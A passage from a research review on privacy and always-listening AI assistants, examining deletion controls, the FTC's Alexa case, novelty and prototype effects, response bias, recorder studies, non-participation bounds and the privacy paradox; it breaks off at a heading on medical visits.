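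Cofone argues that privacy decisions look inconsistent because people are uncertain about risk. If so, the students may not have been careless. They didn't know how the researchers or other readers might use their answers, and they could reasonably have taken a permission box as a sign that the researchers were careful with data. On that view, a reassuring control does harm mainly when it misleads people about how the company behaves.

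### Whether control wins acceptance

*REMORA*, a paper on a memory assistant, argues that control persuades people to accept an assistant that listens. In its survey of 50 people, 92% were at least slightly concerned about privacy, yet 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to a listening assistant. The paper concludes that people are concerned about control over the stored record rather than the recording itself.

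That may be true, but the survey can't show it because the researchers didn't vary how much control participants would have over their recordings. They asked everyone whether they would feel comfortable with a wearable or app listening to their conversations "with consent". None of the ten questions mentioned deleting or reviewing recordings. To test the claim, the researchers could have told half of the participants that they could delete everything and the other half that they could not, then compared the answers.

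The 64% also combines "yes" with "maybe", which is not acceptance. Even the combined figure is uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 50% to 76%. The question was about comfort, and according to the paper, such answers are a poor guide to continued use once recording is continuous. The paper also notes that most respondents came from one city and largely from one institution's network.

Written comments in the survey were mostly about data security and unauthorized access. A delete button helps with those only indirectly, by leaving less data to steal. The engineers in the AutoMeet survey cared more about an easy way to start and stop recording than about deletion afterward, which suggests that some people object to the recording itself.

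The developers also tried the assistant with 10 people who had memory difficulties. The participants needed a short explanation before using it, and their comfort depended on understanding what it was recording. The sessions were brief and scripted, with researchers present, so they don't show whether a delete button would keep people comfortable for months.

### What deletion has to reach

If people accept a listening assistant because they can delete what it keeps, deletion has to work, and that takes more than removing a conversation from a list. The table shows what could remain after Dana's coffee with Luis.

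| What could remain | Example | Can Dana check that it is gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Both friends' voices | Only that her app no longer plays it |
| Transcript | Luis's remark about his seizure | Only that her app no longer shows it |
| Summary | Notes on the trip | Only that her app no longer shows it |
| Search index | Data that helps the assistant find the conversation | Partly, by searching for it |
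| Inferred profile | A guess that Luis has epilepsy | Partly, by asking what the assistant remembers |
| Copies sent to apps | A search query that mentions a seizure | No, unless the other company lets her see its records |
| Other people's copies | A calendar entry or forwarded summary | Only by asking them |
| Trained models | The effect of the conversation on a model | No |

REMORA shows how a deleted conversation can survive by accident. Its early versions stored memories in one database, the relationships between them in another, and embeddings in a third. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a passage means, so that a search for "medicine" can find a conversation about "tablets". A memory had to be deleted from all three databases, and if one deletion failed, the assistant could still find the memory in that database.

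*REMORA*'s developers moved everything into one database, where a single operation deletes a memory along with its embedding, its tags, its links to other memories and any citations of it in past answers. If any part of the deletion fails, nothing is deleted. But *REMORA* sends speech to outside companies for transcription, and its developers have not checked whether deletion extends to those companies' logs.

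When a user corrects a memory, REMORA changes its future answers but keeps the earlier version so that the user can see what it originally captured. This is useful when the software has misheard a name. But if it had wrongly recorded that Luis has epilepsy, Dana might correct the note without realizing that the original was still stored.

Information that an assistant saves from a recording can remain after the recording is deleted. Children's advocates demonstrated this in a video, Courthouse News reported. A child told an Amazon Echo Dot Kids Edition to remember that she was allergic to walnuts, and an adult then tried to delete everything, including the recordings and transcripts. When the child asked Alexa what it remembered, the answer still included the walnut allergy. Amazon said the product complied with children's privacy law.

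Anyone could repeat that test at home, but it can only prove that deletion failed. Even if the assistant's answers show no trace of a conversation, the assistant may still store a copy that it doesn't use in its answers. Deletion is even harder to check in a trained model. Training on a conversation slightly changes many of the numbers inside the model, so there is no single entry to remove. A company can stop using a deleted transcript for future training, but a model already trained on it may still contain information from it.

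### What happened to deleted Alexa data

The clearest evidence that a delete button can mislead people comes from a case against Amazon by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC accused Amazon of deceiving Alexa users about deletion and of breaking a law that protects children's data. Amazon settled, so no court ruled on whether the accusations were true.

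Alexa saves a request as an audio file and a written transcript. Amazon told users they could delete their voice recordings. According to the FTC, when users did so, Amazon deleted the files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere in a form it could use to develop products. For at least a year, it also gave 30,000 employees access to users' voice recordings, although many of them had no business need for it.

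Location data from the Alexa app had a similar problem. The FTC alleged that Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was keeping locations users had deleted, but didn't act until September 2019 and didn't fully fix the problem until early 2022. Users had no way to find out whether their locations had actually been deleted.

In the same case, the Department of Justice's *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2023) states that until September 2019, Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless a parent deleted them. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Their speech was valuable to Amazon because children speak differently from adults, and the FTC said that Amazon used unlawfully kept recordings to help train Alexa to understand children.

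The settlement required Amazon to pay $25 million, tell users about its retention and deletion practices, and delete children's inactive accounts. It also barred the company from creating or improving any product with voice and location data that customers had asked it to delete. This ban covers future training, which users can't monitor themselves.

These events concern an assistant that mostly recorded requests, and Amazon may handle deletion much better now. But they show that users' own checks aren't enough to confirm deletion, so without an outside audit, users have to trust the company. Auditors with access to the company's databases could trace a test conversation through every system and see whether deletion removed it.

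### What current terms promise

Keeping less data from the start is more reliable than deleting it later. If Bee discards audio as Amazon says, nobody can replay Luis's voice, and Dana doesn't have to remember to delete a recording. But that promise covers only audio, the first row of the table, and not Bee's transcripts, summaries or draft emails.

Someone other than the speaker often decides how long an automated notetaker's meeting notes are kept. Notes from Google Meet follow the organization's retention rules, so an employee who regrets a remark can't shorten the retention period. Deleting her own copy of the notes also doesn't delete her manager's.

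A company can also withdraw a control after people have come to rely on it, as Amazon did in March 2025 when it removed the setting for processing Alexa requests locally. People who had bought an Echo speaker because of that setting could only accept the change or stop using Alexa on it.

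## Novelty and tolerance for research prototypes

Xia and colleagues suggested that CrossTalk's participants were comfortable partly because the assistant was new to them and was a research prototype. Both reasons depend on the conditions of the study. Participants used CrossTalk for about half an hour, with a researcher on the call, and never had to decide whether to keep it. The owner of an Echo speaker, by contrast, may live with it for years while Amazon changes the terms.

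### Telling the explanations apart

The novelty effect is a change in how people feel about something or use it because it is new, and it fades as they get used to it. Prototype tolerance means accepting from a research prototype what one would not accept from a commercial product. This tolerance does not necessarily fade, since people could keep making allowances for as long as they believe they are helping with research.

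Novelty and tolerance for research prototypes are easy to confuse with other reasons for being comfortable. Suppose Dana tries a listening assistant in a university laboratory and says that it doesn't bother her. She may have stopped noticing the microphone because it is always there. This is habituation, which makes people calmer over the weeks, whereas a fading novelty effect makes them less enthusiastic. Or she may be polite because the student who built the assistant is sitting opposite her, and might answer differently if a stranger asked. Or she may trust the university with her data. That trust would extend to a finished app from the same university, but not to a prototype from a company she has never heard of.

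### Whether comfort fades with surprise

According to the novelty argument, people accept some loss of privacy because the assistant surprises them, which makes it seem more valuable. The loss would then start to bother them once the surprise wears off.

CrossTalk seems to have surprised some people. Besides the participant who called it "magical", P8 found its recommendations "really surprising and unexpected". But Xia and colleagues didn't measure surprise, so it's unclear how many other participants felt it or whether the most surprised people were also the most comfortable.

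Surprise can also put people off. In October 2026, about two weeks after Amazon relaunched its Bee wearable, *Bee Here Now* (Siegler, 2026) called the wearable "pretty amazing" for a $75 device. A few weeks later, *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) described a watch that captured conversations Cox wasn't part of. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Cox's account of sitting in a café, "shocked" to find that the watch had summarized a barista's chats with other customers. These are writers' first impressions of new gadgets, so they only illustrate that the same kind of device can delight one person and alarm another.

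It is hard to tell from CrossTalk whether surprise led people to value the program, because it was also useful. P8 liked not having to search a PDF by hand, which would save just as much effort once the program was familiar. A small experiment in *Steering While It Speaks* (2026) comes closer to isolating novelty. For four weeks, its author alternated between two ways of controlling a spoken briefing, one of which changed the briefing as it played. All of that method's advantage came in the first week, when it was new. However, the interface also changed just before the second week, and the only participant was the author, who had built the system and was traveling for most of the fourth week.

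The 2019 survey of imagined always-listening assistants provides better evidence that people are willing to give up privacy in return for value. But its participants were rating usefulness, and nobody has shown that a moment of delight has the same effect.

*Virtual Agent Tutors in Sheltered Workshops* (2025) cites an experiment in which people's interest in a task dropped after their second session with a chatbot, compared with people who had a human partner. If the novelty of listening assistants fades as quickly, an hour-long study measures people's interest when it is highest.

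A tool can stay useful after its novelty fades, though. *Not Just Novelty* (2024), a paper on the long-term use of AI tools, notes that people abandon some technologies once they know them well but continue to find others useful, and that familiarity can even make a tool seem more useful. This is especially plausible for an assistant with a memory. On the first day, Dana's assistant has nothing to remind her about, but by March it has months of conversations to draw on, which she might not want anyone to keep.

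Disappointment doesn't always lower acceptance either. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at a US state transportation department before and after they tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Among people whose acceptance of it fell, 86% had expected to use it for data and charts, but only 38% said afterward that they had. Among people whose acceptance held steady or improved, the figure also dropped, from 71% to 44%. Those people presumably found enough other uses for it.

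The argument also depends on people starting to mind being recorded once they value an assistant less. Dana might stop reading the suggestions after a month but never get around to turning the assistant off. She would give up as much privacy as before for less help, and might not think about it until somebody asked her.

### When comfort grows with use

Familiarity could instead make people more accepting. Consistent with this idea, smart speaker owners in the 2019 survey and regular voice-assistant users in the Jarvis study by Oh and colleagues were more willing than others. But this may only be because people who are already more accepting choose to use such products.

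*Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, has the same weakness. Wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned about privacy, but the study compared different people at one time, so the experienced wearers may never have been very worried. Bystanders' concern was high regardless of how familiar they were with the glasses. Familiarity alone was therefore not enough to predict lower concern, and wearers may have been less concerned because they benefit from the glasses and control the camera.

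Following the same people over time is more informative. For *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) put Amazon Echo Dots in the homes of 13 people who lived alone and had never used a voice assistant. Their average age was 76. At first, six doubted that the device would be useful, and five weren't sure they could work it. After eight weeks, 11 said they were "totally comfortable" or had begun to rely on it.

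These participants didn't behave as the novelty argument predicts. They cared most about alarms, reminders, weather reports and shopping lists, none of which is very surprising, and one said she had only got into using the device in the last few weeks. But they were mostly talking about being comfortable operating it, not about letting a company hear them. An Echo Dot also records far less than an always-listening assistant, particularly in the home of someone who lives alone. The researchers installed the devices, checked in every week to help with problems and let participants keep them, which is support that a paying customer doesn't get.

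Use can last much longer than eight weeks. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome for nine months and found no lasting decline. The person generally made 600 to 850 requests a month, mainly for entertainment and practical help. The busiest month came just after a period when the device was unavailable, so it might have felt new again. One person may not be typical, but nine months of steady use is hard to attribute to novelty.

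An older experiment shows why getting used to a microphone differs from accepting it. In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) installed video cameras with microphones in ten Finnish households and logged what people did on their computers, phones and televisions. The 12 participants had volunteered through an internet advertisement. They filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

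According to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), an announcement from Aalto University, the surveillance annoyed, worried or angered all but one participant. They found the logging of their computers as disturbing as the cameras, partly because it exposed their online conversations. Their reactions leveled off after about three months, but this doesn't necessarily mean they had grown comfortable, because nearly everyone had changed their behavior to limit what the system could observe. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others moved them out of the house. One household quit after six months because it found the loss of privacy unbearable.

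Oulasvirta and colleagues conclude that people can get used to surveillance even if they oppose it. Their new habits worked only while life was predictable, and an unexpected guest could upset them. If Luis learned to save his medical news for walks without Dana's phone, he might truthfully say that her assistant no longer bothered him. Survey researchers would count him as comfortable, although he had learned to avoid being recorded.

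The Finnish households lived with surveillance but had no assistant helping them, so their experience is weak evidence of how people react when they get something in return. It does show that researchers need to ask people what they have stopped saying near the microphone, as well as how they feel about it.

### What people forgive in a prototype

A study of a research prototype is usually short, a researcher is there to help, an ethics committee has often reviewed the plan, and nobody is trying to sell advertising. Participants may therefore excuse mistakes and data practices that would annoy them in a product they had bought.

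Participants did excuse some of CrossTalk's mistakes. P4 noticed that it often missed the right keyword but said "that's OK because it removes half the work". Saving work is a reason to forgive a commercial product too. P6 was less patient and described the speech recognition as "laggy and unresponsive". Xia and colleagues quote two comments about privacy in this discussion, but neither mentions that CrossTalk was a research project, so it remains their guess that participants were more tolerant because it was a prototype.

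Forgiving an assistant's mistakes is also different from forgiving how it handles data. Users can see when it shows the wrong map, and they lose only a few seconds, but a transcript that stays on a server could cause them trouble years later without their ever knowing why.

If participants did make allowances for CrossTalk's data practices, they may have been right to. They talked about travel and a made-up company for half an hour, so even a complete leak would have revealed little about them. A commercial wearable may hear thousands of hours of real conversation, which its maker may have a use for. In its headline, TechRadar's *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations* calls Bee's potential to turn conversations into shopping opportunities "deeply unsettling". Connecting Bee to Amazon's store is optional, but a typical university study has no store to connect to.

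However, unfinished software can be worse at protecting data, as REMORA's early problems with deletion showed. CrossTalk ran on a server from Heroku, a commercial hosting company, and used Google's language service, so any participants who thought their words stayed within a university would have been mistaken.

Some researchers see privacy risks in their own prototypes. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes an always-on AI agent for smart glasses, which four members of the research team wore from February through March 2026 while commuting, cooking, shopping and socializing. They tested it on themselves partly because they thought the privacy concerns of constant recording were best managed within the team. Another reason was that the agent needed access to the wearer's email, calendar and files, which was impractical to arrange for outsiders in a short study.

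Whether people are mistaken to tolerate a research prototype depends on why they agree to it. Someone who agrees because the transcript will cover only an hour of role-play has judged the risk well, but someone who assumes that researchers delete everything is guessing. A company would be wrong to cite either person's answers as evidence that customers will accept its product.

A company might make people similarly comfortable with a product by offering similar terms. Most of the engineers whom Baeuerle and colleagues surveyed accepted recording on the promise of deletion, and a company could promise the same. If the terms reassured the engineers, they should accept the product too, but they might not if they were being lenient because the system was a proof of concept.

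### Pleasing the person who made it

People may also overstate how much they like a technology because they are talking to its maker. Psychologists call the cues that lead participants to guess what a researcher hopes to find "demand characteristics". Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of these cues by interviewing 450 men in Bangalore, India, of whom 250 drove auto rickshaws and 200 were students at an elite scientific institute (*“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, 2012).

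An interviewer showed each man a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other. She said that one phone used "my new player" and asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. In the first experiment, the videos were identical. The two interviewers, a local woman and a foreign woman who needed a translator to speak to the drivers, each interviewed 50 drivers and 50 students.

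| Interviewer and participants | Preferred her video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interviewer, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Foreign interviewer, students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local interviewer, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Local interviewer, students | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 103 | 41 | 56 |

Overall, participants were 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's video as the other one. Drivers who spoke to the foreign interviewer were 5 times as likely to prefer hers. She may have had more influence because of her higher social status, her translator, or both.

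In the second experiment, the researchers made one video obviously worse, with about one twenty-eighth as many pixels and half as many frames per second. When the interviewer claimed neither video as their own, only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer said the worse one was hers, 27 of 50 drivers and 10 of 50 students preferred it. When the local interviewer, who tested only drivers, claimed it, 18 of 50 preferred it.

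Many participants seem to have meant what they said. One student said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate, which reduced the blur, although both phones showed the same video. Dell and colleagues concluded that people believed the interviewer's video was better and found reasons to support that belief. An anonymous questionnaire might not remove the bias, because knowing what the researcher made can change what people think they saw.

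The CrossTalk experimenter ran both the demonstration and the interview, so a similar bias is likely. The students in Dell and colleagues' study are the closest match for CrossTalk's students and technology workers. When the videos were identical, 49 of the 100 students preferred the one the interviewer claimed as hers, and 25 preferred the other. An even split would have been 37 each, so her claim seems to have swayed about 12 in 100. When she claimed the worse video, her claim swayed 9 in 50, or 18 in 100. In a group of 13, either rate would come to about two people.

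By that rough estimate, a wish to please could account for a couple of the 12 participants who said they were comfortable, but not most of them. The true effect could be larger, since CrossTalk participants spent an hour with the experimenter rather than two or three minutes. It could also be smaller, because people who say they are comfortable being transcribed might be transcribed again, whereas praising a video has no consequences for them.

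Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design they are testing and to ask for facts rather than opinions. A researcher studying a listening assistant could ask people when they last turned it off and what they were about to discuss.

### Why falling use says little about privacy

Tracking use in a real deployment, as Xia and colleagues recommended, would avoid some of the problems with asking people how they feel, but it wouldn't show why use changed. If use fell after a month, people might have become worried about privacy, or they might just be bored or disappointed.

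Long and Chilton (2023) interviewed people about their smart speakers and identified four main reasons for not using them, none of which was privacy. Speaking and listening were slow, the devices couldn't handle complex tasks, their features were hard to discover, and people misunderstood how they worked. Early accounts of Apple's Siri Recap include similar complaints. Tangermann reports that one reviewer's watch summarized TikTok videos she had seen as though they were part of her life. She might well stop reading such summaries, but that wouldn't show that she minded the recording.

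Use also depends on need. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes an AI system that lets managers practice difficult workplace conversations aloud. More than 40,000 managers used it over six months, but only 22% came back for another session. Managers used it about four times as much as usual in the two weeks before performance reviews were due. Use would therefore drop steeply after the deadline even if no manager's opinion of the system had changed.

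Steady use can be just as misleading when people can't easily refuse, as with the notetaker in a weekly meeting. A wearable keeps listening even when its owner ignores its suggestions, so researchers need to count the hours it records separately from the suggestions people open. People may open fewer suggestions because they are bored, but if they start pausing the microphone before certain conversations, they are probably thinking about privacy.

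Few studies have followed people long enough to observe such changes. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) found that use seems to settle down after a playful phase, but that there was a lack of data covering more than days or months. It left open how people's views on privacy change over longer periods. Research on AI in meetings is even more limited. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) reports a three-week field study, but the meeting platform had no AI in the first week. Only 10 people attended their meetings in both of the remaining weeks.

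### A test that could separate the explanations

To find out why people are comfortable, researchers could give the same listening assistant to several hundred people for three months and vary how they describe it. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that it is a research prototype and the other half that it is a commercial product. Both descriptions could be true if a university and a company had developed it together and the company was about to sell it. Within each half, some people would get a brief explanation and others a full account of what the assistant infers, who receives the data and how long they keep it. The actual terms would be the same for everyone.

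An outside survey firm would ask participants how comfortable they are on the first day, after a month and after three months. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in their answers.

| Main reason for comfort | Over three months | With the label "product" | With fuller details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Steady if the suggestions stay good | No change | Lower only if the details outweigh the help |
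| Novelty | Falls | No change | No change |
| Habituation | Rises | No change | No change |
| Prototype tolerance | Steady | Lower | The gap between the labels may close |
| Not knowing the terms | Steady until people learn them | No change | Lower |

The most useful comparison combines the last two columns. If people given the brief explanation are more comfortable with the prototype, but people who know the full terms are not, that would mean the extra comfort came from assuming the prototype was safer. If both groups are more comfortable with it, they are probably being generous to researchers or trusting the university. A third label, "company prototype", could separate those two reasons, because trust in a university shouldn't extend to a company.

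Comfort could also stay level because fading novelty lowers it while growing habituation raises it. To detect this, the survey would have to ask how surprising and useful the suggestions were that week, and how often people noticed that the assistant was listening. The developers would need to keep the software unchanged for the whole three months, or the effect of a new feature could be mistaken for a change in attitude, as it might have been in *Steering While It Speaks*. To measure participants' wish to please, the assistant's developer, rather than the survey firm, could interview a small random group.

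This would take far more than 13 people. If 90% were comfortable with the prototype and 75% with the product, a study would need about 100 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the fuller explanation closes that gap would take even more people. If the explanation brought comfort to 75% under both labels, researchers would need about 230 people in each of the four groups, or more than 900 in total.

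They would also have to keep surveying the people who quit. If the least comfortable participants drop out, as one of the Finnish households did, average comfort among those who remain will rise even if nobody changes their mind.

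## Whether people agree to be recorded when the choice is real

Willingness to be recorded shows in behavior, but even a study of more than 900 people would mostly collect answers to questions. Luis might tell a survey firm that Dana's assistant doesn't bother him. It would be better evidence if he still talked about his seizure with her phone on the table, knowing he could easily ask her to turn it off.

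### From answers to behavior

Few studies observe anything like that. The table lists what researchers observe instead, from the least realistic to the most.

| What researchers observe | Example | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical answer | Dana says she would let an assistant listen | She loses nothing if she is wrong about herself |
| A simulated choice | She picks apps for an imaginary assistant | No microphone is on |
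| Agreement to one recording | She lets her doctor record a visit | She may only want to please the doctor |
| Continued use | She wears a recorder for a week | People who dislike recorders never started |
| Not pausing or deleting | She could erase a conversation but keeps it | She may not know what it contains |

More realistic evidence isn't always more reliable. Keeping a recording is strong evidence that Dana is willing if she has played it back and could delete it with one tap, but it is no evidence if she doesn't know where to find it. Half of the Google users whom Sharma and Mondal surveyed had never heard of the page where they could delete their recordings. Similarly, agreeing to be recorded is weaker evidence of willingness when it is awkward to say no.

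### Choosing apps for an imaginary assistant

People don't always do what they say they will, so Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, had them choose whether to install apps for an always-listening assistant. Because no such assistant was on sale yet, the researchers invented one called ALVA and built an app store for it. ALVA had no features until its owner installed apps, which came from unnamed outside developers. Liu and Malkin expected people to install more apps if they were comfortable with ALVA's privacy protection, but cautioned that this link was unproven.

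ALVA came in three versions:

- **No protection:** every app received all the audio that ALVA picked up.
- **Topic limits:** an app received only speech about its subject, so a flight-booking app would hear any conversation about travel.
- **Network limits:** ALVA processed speech on the device and sent an app's developer only what the app needed, such as a destination and a price.

The researchers recruited 214 people through Prolific. Their average age was 35, and 87% had some experience with voice assistants. Each person learned about one randomly chosen version and answered questions to check their understanding. They then browsed 18 apps, including a calendar, a recipe search and a "swear jar" that counted expletives, and installed any they thought they would use if somebody gave them an ALVA. Afterward they repeated these steps with a different version. The table shows the average number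 of apps they installed.

| Protection | First visit | Second visit | Second visit, people who opened permissions | Second visit, people who never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Topic limits | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Network limits | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Protection made almost no difference on the first visit, but on the second, people installed clearly fewer apps when ALVA had no protection. To check whether this was luck, Liu and Malkin randomly reshuffled the results among the versions 100,000 times. Only about 1 reshuffle in 1,000 produced a gap as large as the one between no protection and network limits, and about 15 in 1,000 produced a gap as large as the one between no protection and topic limits. The two kinds of protection did not clearly differ from each other.

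Average installs were lower on the second visit for every version, and much lower for the version without protection. Everyone who saw the unprotected version second had recently seen a protected one, so they knew what was missing. The drop therefore doesn't establish that protection persuades people to install more apps. People buying a real assistant usually see only one set of terms, so their situation is closer to the first visit. Liu and Malkin acknowledge that the first visit may better represent people who are new to such a store.

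Each app also had a permissions section that explained what it could receive, but only 62 people (29%) opened one for any app on either visit. These people responded strongly to protection on their second visit, while the other 152 showed no statistically clear response. Liu and Malkin conclude that privacy influenced the people who paid attention to permissions. But people who already cared about privacy were probably more likely to open the permissions, so reading them may not have changed anyone's mind.

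The people who skipped the permissions still had some information, because they had already been told how their version of ALVA worked. They too installed fewer apps without protection, although the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance. Another passage in the paper puts the number of people who did not look at permissions when installing apps at 185, not 152. Of those 185, 55 gave privacy as a reason for choosing different apps on the two visits. Whichever count is right, many people who skipped the permissions thought that privacy had affected their choices.

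Participants' stated preferences were clearer than their installs. Among those who compared no protection with topic limits, 69% preferred the limits, and 70% preferred network limits to no protection. Overall, 57% said they preferred one version because it was more private. Only one person said outright that they weren't worried about their information getting out.

This was still a simulation, in which nobody's conversations were sent anywhere. It also asked people to imagine they already had an ALVA, so the number of installs shows how they might use one rather than whether they would set one up at home. When Liu and Malkin asked about that separately, most people said they would probably set up an ALVA with either kind of protection, but not one with neither.

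### Wearing a real recorder

Psychologists have recorded everyday talk since 2001 with a device called the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR). Computer scientists have since looked for uses for a continuous stream of recorded speech, as in *Repurposing Conversation* (McMillan, Loriette and Brown, 2015).

Manson and Robbins (2017) enrolled 96 students in a California study for *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*. Each student wore an iPod clipped to their clothes for three days. It recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes between 6 a.m. and midnight, and the students couldn't tell when it was recording. Those who completed the study received a $50 gift card.

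That schedule produces about 260 clips per person, or a little over two hours of sound. Before the researchers listened, students could play their clips in private and delete as many as they liked. The 72 who completed everything deleted an average of 1.1% of their clips, or about three each. At least half deleted nothing, and the most anyone deleted was 39.

Such a low rate suggests most of these students were willing to be recorded on the study's terms. The researchers encouraged them to use the delete option. But playing every clip would have taken more than two hours, so some students may have kept clips they never heard, though they had a diary of their activities to help them find sensitive moments.

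Students could also keep a conversation out of the study by taking the recorder off. Judging by the sound of the clips, they weren't wearing it about 8% of the time, far more than the share they deleted. They may have taken it off to shower or play sports, but a student who left it in her room before a difficult phone call would have had nothing to delete. Students rated how much the EAR had changed their behavior at an average of only 1.4 out of 5, so if they were avoiding it, they didn't think they did so often.

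The EAR records only about 4% of the time it is running. A newer study came much closer to an always-listening assistant. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) paid 14 people $100 each to wear a smartwatch that listened all day for 7 to 10 days. Whenever it detected speech, it sent two or three minutes of audio for transcription. The researchers' software then deleted the audio and replaced names with labels. Together, the participants contributed more than 1,000 hours of recordings.

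Afterward, participants reviewed their transcripts on a website and removed an average of 0.16%, or fewer than 100 words each, leaving roughly 50,000 words per person. Some may have read everything and been happy with it, but others may have skimmed, as most people would with transcripts that long.

The review also covered only words, not what software could conclude from them. Samaradivakara and colleagues used a language model to search the transcripts for patterns, such as deflecting when challenged by a person in authority, so they could predict what each wearer was likely to do next in a conversation. The participants later marked 114 of these patterns as behaviors they wanted to change. Someone could be happy to leave a conversation about shopping in the transcript but not want an assistant to conclude that they are an impulsive buyer.

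Both studies show that some people will wear a recorder for days and delete very little, but not how common such people are, because all the participants had volunteered.

### The people who never take part

Manson and Robbins checked whether their volunteers were unusual by comparing them with 162 students at the same university who had only filled in questionnaires. The volunteers were more conscientious, which makes sense because they had to charge a recorder every night. They also scored moderately lower on emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety and fear. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the comparison group would be more emotional than the average volunteer.

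Manson and Robbins think anxious students may be more reluctant to let researchers hear their daily lives. They couldn't test this properly because the questionnaire had only two questions about anxiety. If they are right, studies of recording tend to lose the people it would bother most, before anyone asks them a question.

Refusals can have a large effect on a study's results. Suppose researchers invite 100 people to live with a listening assistant and 40 decline. If 54 of the 60 who take part say they are comfortable, the researchers can correctly report that 90% of participants were comfortable. But they don't know how the 40 who declined would have felt. The share of comfortable people among all 100 could be anywhere from 54%, if none of those 40 would have been comfortable, to 94%, if all of them would have been.

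If a share *r* of the people invited decline and a share *c* of the rest are comfortable, the share of everyone invited who would be comfortable is between (1 − *r*) × *c* and (1 − *r*) × *c* + *r*. These limits differ by *r*, the refusal rate, so inviting 10,000 people instead of 100 would not bring them closer together. Only persuading a larger share of people to take part, or finding out why they refused, would do that.

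Researchers rarely publish the reasons people give for refusing, but *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments* (Gao, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) does. The system it describes listened for anger and arguments in the homes of people caring for someone with dementia, then sent the caregiver advice on managing their emotions. Six households completed four months with it, and the paper lists why 68 others did not join.

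| Reason for not joining | Number |
|---|---|
| Worried about privacy | 17 |
| Did not reply to the screening call | 15 |
| Not interested | 12 |
| Too much of a burden | 10 |
| Other, such as the patient's death | 9 |
| Not eligible | 3 |
| No longer wanted to take part | 2 |

The paper describes the 17 people both as a quarter of those who turned the study down and as 25% of all potential participants. The first description fits the numbers, because 17 is a quarter of the 68 who did not join. If the only households that joined were the six that finished, privacy put off 17 of 74, or 23%. But 18 of the 68 were ineligible or never replied, so they gave no view about the study. Without them, privacy was the reason in 17 of 50 cases, or 34%. Some of the people who said they were "not interested" may also have been worried about privacy.

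These people refused even though the researchers offered considerable protection. Households could choose the hours when the system ran and turn it off whenever they liked. The researchers also told them that the system would record their tone of voice but not what they said. Yet the paper describes five people listening to saved clips of participants' voices to check the software's accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' assurance, so the people who declined may have been right to be cautious.

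After four months, five of the six households (83%) said the researchers had addressed their privacy concerns. If the 17 who stayed away because of privacy are included, the share is 5 of 23, or 22%. In the sixth household, the person with dementia unplugged the system because he feared it was listening outside its set hours. The researchers showed the household the recording times to prove that it wasn't. He didn't leave the study, so a count of households that completed it would include his as willing to be recorded.

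### Why worried people still agree

In the ALVA study, most people gave privacy as a reason for preferring one version, but most never opened an app's permissions. This looks like the privacy paradox. One interpretation is that behavior reveals what people value, so people who won't click on a tab to find out what an app can hear can't care very much about privacy.

Liu and Malkin disagree. They note that researchers often explain the paradox by a lack of usable alternatives, and they blame the way app stores present permissions. People had also ignored the permissions that smartphones displayed before an app was installed, and phone makers switched to runtime permissions. The payment may also have discouraged reading. Participants received a flat $3.75, so reading the permissions pages lowered their hourly rate.

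Cofone's explanation, that people are unsure how risky disclosure is, would also fit. Someone who doubts they would learn anything useful from reading the permissions has a reason to skip them.

People who worry about privacy but agree to be recorded may often be consistent, because their concern is usually general, while the decision is about one recording on particular terms. Dana can object to companies that keep people's conversations for years and still let an assistant hear her plan a walk. She would be inconsistent only if she knowingly accepted what she had objected to. Researchers could test for this by asking people which conversations they would never record, then checking whether they turned the recorder off when one began.

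The paradox could also reflect resignation, which is agreeing to something unwanted because refusing seems pointless. Resigned and indifferent people both tap "agree" and delete nothing, but only the resigned would start refusing if it became easy and effective. Resignation can be a reasonable response to experience. Someone who has read the FTC's accusations about deleted Alexa recordings, for example, might see little reason to keep deleting them. A low deletion rate could therefore reflect either trust in a company or distrust of it.

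People also agree because it is hard to say no to someone's face. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them over for an experimenter to search. Nearly all of them complied, although most people who only imagined the request thought a reasonable person would refuse.

The phone experiment suggests that people can sound more protective of their privacy in a survey than they are in real life, because a survey leaves out the pressure of someone standing there waiting for an answer. People who have never felt that pressure may also judge others too harshly, and take a yes as proof that someone didn't mind. An employee whose manager wants to record a meeting has even more reason to give in.

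### Agreement in routine medical visits

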